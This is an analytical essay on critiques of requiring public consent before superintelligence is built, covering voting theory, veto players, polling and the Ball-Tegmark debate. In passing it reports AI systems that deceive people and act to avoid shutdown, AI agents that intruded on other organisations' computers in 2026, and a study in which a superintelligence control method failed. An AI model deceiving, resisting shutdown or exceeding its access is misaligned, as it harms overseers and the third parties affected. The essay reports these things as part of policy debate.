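# Objections to requiring public consent for superintelligence: populism, vetocracy and status quo bias

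## What a public consent requirement is and what critics say against it

A public consent requirement bars anyone from building or using a technology until the public has approved it. Such proposals have become prominent in the debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence, and no American law requires them to ask the public first. Supporters of a consent requirement think a few firms should not make a decision that affects everyone. Critics think the requirement would give the decision to the wrong people or leave nobody able to make it.

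The best-known proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its signatories, who numbered more than 71,000 by July 2026, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so public support could not end the prohibition without scientific agreement, or the reverse. The Statement does not specify who counts as the public, how anyone would measure buy-in, or how much support would count as strong.

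### Four objections

Superintelligence is a technical subject, most voters have never studied it, and adding up millions of uninformed opinions may not produce an informed one. A 1785 result by Nicolas de Condorcet makes this worry precise for a group voting on a question of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a technology is safe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, the result assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of answering correctly and that voters make their mistakes independently. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority's reliability falls toward zero as the group grows. With *p* = 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right about 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters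 less than 0.1% of the time.

This is damning only if voters do worse than chance. If people know nothing and guess at random, *p* = 0.5, and their vote is as likely to be right as wrong. They would do worse only if they shared an error, such as believing a false scare. The Statement also leaves scientists to judge whether superintelligence is safe and the public to decide whether they want it. These questions are not fully separate, because people who wrongly believe a safe technology is dangerous will not want it. Still, the critic has to show that the public would keep refusing out of error even after scientists had agreed that superintelligence was safe.

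The charge of vetocracy concerns minorities rather than majorities. Vetocracy is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many actors can block decisions that few get made. He applied it to the United States in *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (The American Interest, 2013), where he argued that checks and balances had made it extremely difficult to make collective decisions by electoral majority. One of his examples, taken from the legal scholar Robert Kagan, is the harbour at Oakland, California. In the 1970s the port began planning to dredge it for a new class of larger container ships. The port needed approval from the Environmental Protection Agency, the Army Corps of Engineers, two federal fisheries and wildlife agencies, and the Californian counterparts of all these, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic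 material. The final plan came in 1994, and its cost was many times the original estimate.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects something similar from any broad system for licensing AI. Shapira hosted his debate with Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that AI will threaten many established interests simply by being useful, and that those interests would use a licensing regime as a "cudgel" against it. He argued that a rule against catastrophic models could grow into a rule against models that put people out of work. Tegmark preferred to compare AI licensing to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, from the American Enterprise Institute,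 a think tank, lists the FDA among the agencies that suffer from vetocracy.

Other critics suspect that nothing could ever meet the Statement's conditions. The blogger thezvi defended the Statement in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and a reader asked in a comment whether any technology had ever met them, from fire and the printing press to cars and mobile phones. The reader thought all of these had set off a moral panic, but a technology can do that and still have majority approval, so the examples don't prove much. Ball's argument about research is harder to answer. He told Tegmark that developers can't learn whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least big parts of one and studying it under constraint, so a ban that lasts until there is evidence of safety would block the research needed to produce that evidence. Requiring public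 approval could be circular in the same way if people come to accept a technology mainly by using it. An exemption for licensed researchers would break the circle, but Ball thinks it would also create a dangerous monopoly.

Ball's most basic complaint was that the whole idea is "nebulous". A statute prohibiting superintelligence would have to define it, and he expects any definition to cover systems that most people would want. In reply, thezvi treats the Statement as a way to make opposition widely known, with detailed policy to follow. Tegmark answered by proposing an agency to which companies would have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. Such an agency would provide a procedure for meeting the scientific condition, but not for establishing public buy-in.

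The four complaints cannot all be true of the same rule. A rule that requires consent but sets no procedure for obtaining it gives nobody a veto, and a rule that lets ignorant majorities decide does not stop majorities from deciding. Which complaints apply depends largely on what kind of consent the critic has in mind.

### Five kinds of consent

People might use "public consent" to describe any of several arrangements, and the objections apply much more strongly to some than to others. A government could hold one national vote and require a simple majority, or a supermajority such as two thirds. It could seek separate approval from every affected group, which might mean each state, profession or religious community. It could let development go ahead unless an objector sues and wins. Or it could treat a favourable opinion poll as sufficient.

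| Rule | Uninformed majorities | Vetocracy | Impossible test | No procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national majority vote | Applies | Does not apply | Applies only if most people stay opposed | Does not apply |
| Supermajority vote | Applies, and a misinformed minority is enough to block | Applies in part: one large minority can block | Applies more strongly | Does not apply |
| Approval by every affected group | Applies group by group | Applies fully | Applies most strongly | Applies until someone lists the groups |
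| Right of any objector to sue | Does not apply: judges decide | Applies fully | Applies to delay and cost more than to the result | Does not apply |
| Favourable poll | Applies most strongly | Does not apply | Applies only if most people stay opposed | Applies until someone fixes the question and the pollster |

A national majority vote is close to the opposite of vetocracy, because Fukuyama's complaint is that majorities do not get their way. In The American Interest, he offers the British budget as a favourable contrast, since Parliament accepts or rejects it in a single vote, usually within a week or two of seeing it. He warns against requiring approval group by group. Drawing on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider and the economist Mancur Olson, he points out that the groups that manage to organise tend to be richer and better connected than the population as a whole. A rule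 that every group must be satisfied therefore gives those groups the most power.

Polls have a different weakness. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports an American poll that the institute released with the Statement, in which 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. Tegmark described the result as showing that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which seems to count everyone outside the 5%, including the undecided. Neither figure measures buy-in, which would require asking people whether they would accept a superintelligence that scientists had already judged safe. Fukuyama adds that people's views on emotional subjects shift within thirty minutes of face-to-face discussion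 if they share the same information and keep to civil ground rules. He says any organiser of focus groups knows this, but he cites no measurement. If he is even roughly right, a poll of people who have never discussed superintelligence is weak evidence of consent.

### May's theorem and the advantage of changing nothing

Voting theory gives a precise sense in which some of these rules lean towards prohibition. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, took the simplest possible election, a choice between two options, and proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. Write each vote as +1 for building a technology or −1 for not building it, and write the result the same way, with 0 for a tie. The conditions, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, are:

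- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible pattern of votes.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if voters swap ballots with one another, so only the totals matter.
- *Neutrality*: if every voter changes sides, the result changes sides too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if some voters move towards an option and nobody moves away from it, the result cannot move against that option, and a tie turns into a win for it.

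With an even number of voters, anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness together imply majority rule. Suppose the vote splits equally and then every voter changes sides. By anonymity the result must stay the same, because the totals have not changed, but by neutrality it must reverse. The result must therefore be a tie, since only a tie stays the same when reversed. If one voter then changes sides, the side that gained the vote wins by positive responsiveness, and it still wins if it gains more votes.

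A two-thirds requirement fails neutrality because it favors keeping a ban over lifting it. If 60% vote to build and 40% vote against, the technology stays banned, and it would also stay banned if every voter switched sides. This differs from status quo bias in the psychological sense, which is a preference for an option only because it is the present state of affairs. The two-thirds threshold favors the status quo even if voters have no such preference.

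Some opponents of supermajority rules regard this as close to a refutation. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* answers that a breach of neutrality shows only that the rule favours one option and that this needs a justification. People who know they overeat, for example, sensibly put extra obstacles between themselves and food. The essay recommends a supermajority for public spending because organised interests push spending laws through too easily. Jury trials are another example, since the presumption of innocence deliberately favours acquittal. A defender of the Statement can draw on both cases to argue that AI developers are a rich and organised interest, and that a mistaken approval could be far harder to undo than a mistaken refusal. May's theorem cannot settle that argument, because it concerns risks and interests.

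A simple majority rule can also favour prohibition, because May's analysis starts from votes already cast and doesn't cover whether a vote is held. Suppose a ban on building superintelligence stands until a bare majority lifts it in a referendum. The referendum is neutral once people have voted, but if no government ever calls it, the ban stays in force even when 70% of the public would vote to end it. If building is instead legal until a majority forbids it, the same inaction keeps it legal even when 70% would vote to stop it.

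The power to call the vote and word the question therefore matters as much as the threshold. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) shows that whoever controls the question in a referendum can choose their favourite of all the proposals that a majority prefers to the status quo. It also shows how a majority requirement can become a supermajority requirement while the stated threshold stays the same. Suppose the law requires yes votes from more than half of all registered voters, rather than of those who vote. If a share *a* of registered voters abstains, the yes side needs more than 0.5/(1 − *a*) of the ballots. The threshold is two thirds if a quarter abstain and three quarters if a third abstain. If half abstain, even a unanimous vote reaches the threshold without exceeding it. A bloc that will never agree has much the same effect. If 20% of voters would reject superintelligence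 on any terms, a majority requires the support of more than 62.5% of the rest.

### Veto players

Tsebelis's main idea is the veto player, a person or body that must agree before a society can change the status quo. A new law needs the agreement of one veto player in Greece, the Parliament, and three in the United States: the House, the Senate and the President, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override the President.

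An extra veto player can shrink the set of possible policy changes but can never enlarge it, because every player must accept a change. Suppose that AI policies lie on a line from 0, a complete ban, to 10, no limits at all, and that the ban is in force. Each player has a favourite point on the line and accepts any policy closer to it than the ban is. A player whose favourite is 4 accepts anything between 0 and 8, and a player whose favourite is 2 accepts anything between 0 and 4, so the two can agree on any policy between 0 and 4. Adding a player at 1 shrinks that range to between 0 and 2, and adding one whose favourite is the ban itself leaves no change that everyone accepts. Adding a player at 3 to the original pair, however, has no effect, because that player already accepts every policy that the player at 2 accepts. Tsebelis calls such a redundant player "absorbed".

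The effect is large even when nobody is hostile. If ten independent bodies must all approve a project, and each approves with probability 0.9, the project is approved with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. With twenty bodies, the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. In a single majority vote, by contrast, a proposal that 60% of the public supports passes, and the other 40% cannot stop it unless they change some minds.

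Assuming that the bodies decide independently strengthens the critic's case. Agencies that answer to the same government or the same voters tend to agree, and if all ten bodies always agreed, the project would pass with probability 0.9, the same as with one body. So a count of permits and committees overstates the obstruction when many of the bodies would block only what others would already block.

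Europe offers a rough test. Until 1987, the governments of what is now the European Union in practice decided by unanimity in their Council of Ministers, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act brought in qualified majority voting that year. The members then introduced hundreds of pieces of legislation and completed the single market within five years. They had just signed a treaty to create the market, so some of that speed surely reflects how much they wanted it, but before the Act they had lacked the means to complete it.

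A right to sue does not fit neatly into the veto player scheme. Nobody knows in advance how many people will use it, and a litigant is not strictly a veto player, because a court can dismiss the case. Oakland eventually got its dredging plan, but for a project that cannot wait some twenty years, a lawsuit is little different from a veto.

Tsebelis does not call having many veto players good or bad, because that depends on whether the observer likes the status quo. American law does not currently prohibit companies from developing superintelligence, so a ban would change the status quo. It would have to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and be signed by the President. The vetoes that critics expect to entrench a ban therefore protect developers for now.

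### The price of agreement

A low voting threshold lets some people impose decisions on others, and a high one makes decisions hard to reach. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modeled this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, analyzes how a person would choose a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on.

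This person faces two costs. External cost is the harm to expect from other people's decisions. It falls as the required share of votes rises and reaches zero at unanimity, where anyone can block a harmful decision. Decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the bargains people fail to strike. It rises with the required share, and very steeply near unanimity, because the others then need each voter's consent and each voter can demand something in return. The best rule requires the share of votes that minimizes the sum of the two costs. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making* concedes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only decision costs mattered. The model gives no apparent reason to single out 51%.

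Buchanan and Tullock drew cost curves without giving a formula, but a simple one has the right shape. Let *u* be the share of people whom a decision may override, which is about 0.5 under majority rule and 0 under unanimity. Let external cost be *H* × *u* and decision cost be *D*/*u*, where *H* is the possible harm and *D* is the difficulty of agreeing. Their sum is smallest when *u* = √(*D*/*H*). The best rule is therefore roughly a simple majority if *H* is four times *D*, 90% approval if it is a hundred times *D*, and 99% approval if it is ten thousand times *D*.

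The text also states this conclusion in words: a person whom a collective decision could severely harm will accept no rule much short of unanimity. Its example is zoning, where a city that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may first need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. On a quick reading, this supports a consent requirement far stricter than a national majority vote.

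But the decisions they had in mind were ones in which the community restricts rights that people already hold. A ban on superintelligence would do this, since it would stop companies from doing something now lawful with their own money and machines. A developer could therefore cite the chapter to argue that the *ban* should need near-unanimity. In reply, a supporter of the ban could point to the model's comparison of collective decisions with the harm people do one another when everybody acts privately. The model assumes that property law limits this private harm. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the Statement's signatories fear, that assumption fails, because one company could harm the whole world. The situation would then resemble what Buchanan and Tullock call the "any person" rule, which lets any single member act for the entire group and which they rank as the worst for external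 costs. The arithmetic of vetoes also applies to restraint. If ten developers each hold back with probability 0.9, independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.35, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 0.65.

Buchanan and Tullock count lost bargains as part of decision cost. If the public refuses superintelligence, the losses could include medicines and scientific discoveries on a very large scale. The best threshold in the formula depends only on the ratio of *H* to *D*, so multiplying both by a hundred doesn't change it. A supermajority is therefore justified only if the expected harm from a wrong approval is much greater than the expected loss from waiting, however large the possible disaster. That condition is plainly met for thezvi, who thinks that building superintelligence under present conditions could kill everyone. Ball gives the disaster a lower probability and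 expects a ban to hold back a great deal of good, and on those estimates the best threshold in the same model is lower.

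## The Statement on Superintelligence and the charge that it is only a slogan

thezvi compares the Statement with two open letters from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The May letter called for no particular law, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition, but only of superintelligence, so developers could keep improving ordinary AI systems.

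Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. The institute's press release, by Hardin, announces the launch as that day's news but is now dated 27 March 2026. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and several evangelical leaders.

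The signatories had different reasons. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark said Mullen worried mainly about losing control of the technology, which he saw as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that workers with no economic value would come to depend on handouts, and the faith leaders saw an affront to human dignity.

The Statement's supporters also disagree about what it calls for. In the press release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as only a requirement of adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, which leaves out public buy-in. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gives the public a much larger role. He complains that AI developers never asked humanity for permission. He says that the institute did ask and that humanity found the plan unacceptable, but the institute had only polled 2,000 American adults.

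### What the 2025 poll measured

The communications firm Bryson Gillette ran the poll between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the text that respondents read first. This text described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, such as outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. It said that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks.

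The 64% figure combines two groups. About 34% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 30% thought nobody should ever develop it. If the second group meant what they said, no scientific finding would win them over, which matters a great deal for a consent rule. With 30% of voters permanently opposed, a simple majority for building would need more than 71% of everyone else, and a two-thirds majority would need about 95%.

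The 5% who supposedly support the status quo are the people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the firm's report, 16% chose either that answer or leaving development to normal business processes, so about 11% chose the second. That answer is arguably a fairer description of the present situation, yet Tegmark includes the people who chose it in the 95% he counts on his side.

The poll also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations were the top three choices, followed by AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults favoured one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. Someone who wants scientists to decide supports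 the Statement's first condition but may well reject the second, so the poll's majority for holding superintelligence back is not a majority for giving the public the final say.

The firm tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do, and the results bear on the objection that opposition comes from ignorance. Among high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 64% of middling scorers and 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and anyone who knows those things has more reason to worry. People who described themselves as knowledgeable leaned the other way. Unrestricted development had the support of 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge and 52% of people who work in AI. Yet heavy regulation was the AI workers' most popular option, so some of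 them must have endorsed both.

### What later polls add

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls, most of them from September and October. Few pollsters asked about superintelligence by name. The closest match to the Statement is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute made voters choose between policies. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second Bryson Gillette poll.

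| Poll, 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, February | Should superintelligence be prohibited until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, "with strong public support"? | 69% agree, 9% disagree, 24% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled? | 82% agree |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | What should companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the pace, 7% speed up |
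| Quinnipiac University, September | Should companies stop or slow down powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
| Bryson Gillette, September | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | Is AI advancing too quickly? | 71% yes |

The February question comes close to asking about public consent, but it combines public support with scientific consensus, so a person who cares only about scientific consensus would still agree. It also came after eight other questions about AI principles, mostly about human control or responsibility. Even so, 24% were not sure, compared with 13% to 18% for the four other principles about keeping humans in charge. On another question in the same survey, 69% preferred a statement that the public should guide big decisions about AI over a rival statement.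 But the preferred statement also opposed monopolies and promised to share AI's benefits widely, while the rival did not mention who should decide.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to compare three policies in pairs: mandatory safety standards, a ban on systems more powerful than today's, and no regulation. Standards beat the ban by 66% to 21% and no regulation by 78% to 8%, which makes them a Condorcet winner, an option that defeats every rival in a one-against-one majority vote. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, so a campaign that contrasts a ban with an unregulated race is using the comparison that the ban wins.

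The Statement's ban covers much less than the one in that poll, so this does not make the Statement unpopular. A voter can oppose freezing all AI at today's level and still want superintelligence to wait, as the 82% figure suggests. A temporary stop is also easier to accept than an open-ended one. Quinnipiac's options to stop or slow down lasted only until safety could be evaluated, and 30% chose to stop. CBS News gave no end point, and 12% chose to stop.

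Proof of control may not produce public buy-in. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill notes that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others. Scientific agreement that a system will obey its operators might not ease that worry at all.

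### Dean Ball's case

Ball attacked the Statement on social media as soon as it appeared. According to thezvi, Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global authority with enormous power. He took the argument further in his debate with Tegmark the following month.

Ball illustrated the problem of defining superintelligence with an AI system that has largely solved mathematics and fits a century of scientific progress into a decade. It writes code and reasons about law better than any human, and it speeds up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would probably not threaten anyone's control of the world, yet most legal definitions of superintelligence would cover it. He suspected that legislators would set the limit a step or two above existing systems. With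 GPT-5 on the market, for example, they might allow GPT-6 and ban GPT-7 because it sounded frightening.

Ball's worry about a monopoly on safety research is part of a larger worry about tyranny, the outcome he fears most. By tyranny he means that a few people control a decisive tool of violence and most of the population has little power over their own lives. He thinks licensing makes that more likely.

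Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had demanded that nobody *ever* build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the "until" clause was there to win over people like Ball. But that clause requires somebody to decide when its condition has been met, and Ball couldn't see how researchers would gather the evidence under a ban. A demand for a permanent ban can pass as a moral declaration, which doesn't require any such test.

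Tegmark's comparison with biology is a partial answer to the monopoly argument. Scientists who work on dangerous pathogens need special facilities and prior approval, but many laboratories qualify, so licences need not go to a single group. The comparison works less well for AI if only a handful of companies can afford to train the largest models.

### Nine judges or a board of stakeholders

Ball's thought experiment compares two ways of approving a new model. He imagines a law requiring the nine Supreme Court justices to examine every frontier language model before release and vote in public on whether it was likely to take over the world. He would oppose such a law for other reasons, but its results wouldn't trouble him. He expected all nine justices to vote "no" on a useful and well-behaved GPT-7, so the model would pass.

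Now suppose the decision goes to a board of union representatives and other stakeholders. The law requires them to consider whether the model will be good for the economy, whether it could eliminate jobs, and whether it could be dangerous. The board might block the same GPT-7 because it could displace many workers. Ball predicted that real regulation would look more like this board, because many signatories of the Statement had broader and vaguer worries than Tegmark's.

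The example changes both the voters and the question. If the justices had to answer the board's questions, they might block GPT-7 too, since it would eliminate jobs. If the board had to answer the justices' question, it would probably let the model through, although some members might be tempted to vote "yes" to protect their own people. Much of the difference therefore comes from the question. A national vote would also give displaced workers less weight than a board on which their unions hold several seats. Ball mentioned a forecast, which he considered mild, of five million jobs lost over ten years. That is a few per cent of American workers, and the people who would gain from the model could outvote them.

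Under the Statement's two conditions, scientists similarly answer a narrow question and the public an open one. However the ballot is worded, people can still vote against a safe system because it threatens their jobs. Ball regards that as a failure of the procedure, but a supporter of public consent could reply that losing your livelihood is a good reason to withhold consent. If so, the board's refusal is a drawback to weigh against the rule's benefits and does not show that anyone made a mistake.

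Tegmark didn't make this reply, but agreed that Ball had described a real failure mode. He then proposed starting with one light requirement, that companies make a quantitative case before launch that a system will not overthrow the US government. This is close to the question Ball was content to give the justices, and it doesn't give the public a decision to make.

### Safety standards instead of a definition

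Tegmark answered that the law need not define superintelligence. The agency he proposed could work from a list of harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. Medicines are already regulated this way, with no statute banning drugs that cause a particular birth defect. Companies run trials and report all the side effects, and independent experts compare these with the benefits.

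Ball objected that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation authorities, for instance, check that an aeroplane's parts meet standards, down to the chemistry of the turbine blades, but do not make the manufacturer prove that it will never crash. Nobody knows what the equivalent parts of a general-purpose AI system would be. Tegmark suggested setting a target and letting companies work out how to meet it. He said this is how nuclear reactors are regulated, with builders having to show that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. That calculation draws on long experience of how pumps and valves fail, and there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

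In the debate, Ball put the chance that AI seizes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if nothing like an FDA for AI exists, which is about 9,000 times Ball's figure. He also cited a study he co-wrote, in which a leading proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time in the most optimistic scenario tested. A company that relied on this method could never meet Tegmark's standards, so they would work as a ban until someone invented a better method.

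The standards would also take effect later than the Statement's prohibition, because Tegmark proposed a test before *launch* and the Statement would prohibit *development*. Testing at launch would let researchers build the systems they need to study, which would answer Ball's objection about research. But it would not help if a system escaped control before its developer had decided whether to release it. In 2026, as Hendrix notes, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems, in some cases during tests. None of these incidents caused a global loss of control, but they showed that a model can do damage before any launch review.

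Ball's position was also incomplete. He granted that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster whose cost exceeds everything the responsible company owns. For engineered pandemics he recommended physical safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but he had no equivalent for a system that escapes control. There he relied on the companies, which he did not think would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it had they known. The 2026 intrusions support Tegmark's point because they show that developers can misjudge what their own models will do.

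In his closing statement, Ball remarked, fairly, that Tegmark had spent little time defending the Statement itself. By then Tegmark was mostly defending a safety regulator, and Ball had said he might be open to some requirements of that sort, depending on the details.

### Vagueness and common knowledge

Tegmark said that the Statement's vagueness was deliberate. He pointed out that people agreed the law should forbid child pornography before experts settled at what age childhood ends, and he expects political will to come before drafting here too. On social media he had made the same argument about child labour. Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict, and he is right that legislators could look at actual factories and children. Nobody can yet inspect a superintelligence. That makes a ban harder to draft, but it doesn't show that campaigners must finish the drafting before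 they may ask for one.

Ball has elsewhere put the steps of democracy in much the same order as Tegmark. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is then supposed to react. In the debate he added that America's founders distrusted raw democratic impulse and wanted deliberative bodies to balance it. A petition that leads to hearings and a carefully drafted bill would be consistent with both remarks. He could still object that the Statement specifies the remedy before deliberation has started.

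A reader of Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, made the slogan charge most bluntly, calling the proposed ban "a political slogan thinly veiled as a policy proposal". The reader compared it with "defund the police" and "build the wall", which call for action without specifying exactly what to do. The Statement's defenders mostly accept this description but deny that it is a criticism. The blogger Scott Alexander argued, and thezvi agrees, that a vague declaration lets people discover that others share their concern and then work out specific plans. Both call this shared awareness common knowledge.

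A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten legislators all privately want limits on superintelligence, but each will speak up only if at least five others are sure to do the same. Each learns from a confidential poll that the rest agree. They may still stay silent, because none can be sure that the others have seen the poll and will act on it. If all ten sign a public letter, that doubt disappears. According to its preamble, the Statement is meant to create common knowledge, although of opposition among "experts and public figures" rather than among the public.

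On this defence, the Statement can succeed without setting out any procedure. But a letter creates common knowledge only of what its signatories agree on. Mullen and Bannon both oppose a rush to superintelligence, though a bill that addressed loss of control and ignored jobs might keep the support of only one of them. Their signatures are even weaker evidence that they agree on what would count as public buy-in.

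thezvi also points out that many of the Statement's loudest opponents do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so on their own view a sensible ban would barely affect anything in the meantime. This is a good reply to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter while doubting that superintelligence was near. It does less against Ball, who fears that legislators would put the line in the wrong place.

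### Why the threshold is hard to place

Part of Ball's imagined system arrived well before 2030. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*). In November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). P versus NP, perhaps the most famous question in computer science, was still open in early December.

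No one could say exactly when such a system has "largely solved" mathematics, and mathematics is only one subject. Because the Statement's definition covers essentially all cognitive tasks, a statute would need a list of tasks and a passing score. Suppose the list has 20 tasks, one of them mathematics, and the law bans any model that beats all humans at 90% or more of the tasks. A model that wins at 17 scores 85% and is legal. If the drafters had instead listed 11 branches of mathematics separately, the list would have 30 tasks, and the same model would win at 27, score 90% and be illegal.

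Tegmark told Ball that useful definitions exist, and cited a paper he had worked on that scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. The paper shows that researchers can build a scale, but a legislature might still fail to agree on one for superintelligence, since companies would have billions of dollars at stake in how the tasks were counted.

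The proofs support Ball's claim that a system can be extraordinary in one field without being dangerous, but they also count against his timetable. In the debate, he expected formal standards to emerge gradually over the next decade or longer. Some of the abilities he had tentatively expected in 2030 appeared about a year after the debate.

### Who would consent, and how

Ball had doubts about public consent long before the Statement. In a 2024 essay, which the Alexander Hamilton Institute quotes, he wrote that there is no "we" who decides such questions and that "History does not unfold by show of hands." The political theorist Hélène Landemore starts from a similar complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She notes that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future, and offers a plan for including the public. Several people have since tried to turn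 the Statement's demand into a procedure, which suggests that it is more than a slogan.

Most of the attempts deal with safety and leave consent to someone other than the public. In November 2025 a group of researchers drafted an international agreement to show how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. It would postpone superintelligence until adequate measures against its risks were in place, which they thought could take decades. As with any treaty, governments would give the consent. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which a coalition of advocacy groups published in March, repeats both of the Statement's conditions and adds that highly autonomous systems need independent review *before* development if it isn't obvious that people could control them. That closes the gap in Tegmark's launch test, but "strong public buy-in" is still as vague as it was in the Statement.

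People inside AI companies have also made proposals. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (reported by The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The plan has the thresholds that the Statement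 lacks, but leaves the laboratories to agree on them.

Legislation would involve the public at least indirectly. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports a poll on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A later Congress could repeal such a statute, whatever conditions the law set for lifting the ban, so elected representatives would decide whether the public had bought in. The filibuster would give opponents of repeal an advantage, even if most voters wanted superintelligence built.

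*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay Landemore (2026) wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, comes closest to specifying who the public is. It proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments. Citizens' assemblies are usually groups of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who hear from experts and deliberate before making a recommendation. If such an assembly had 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, only about 40 would be American, so the American polls would be a poor guide to its verdict.

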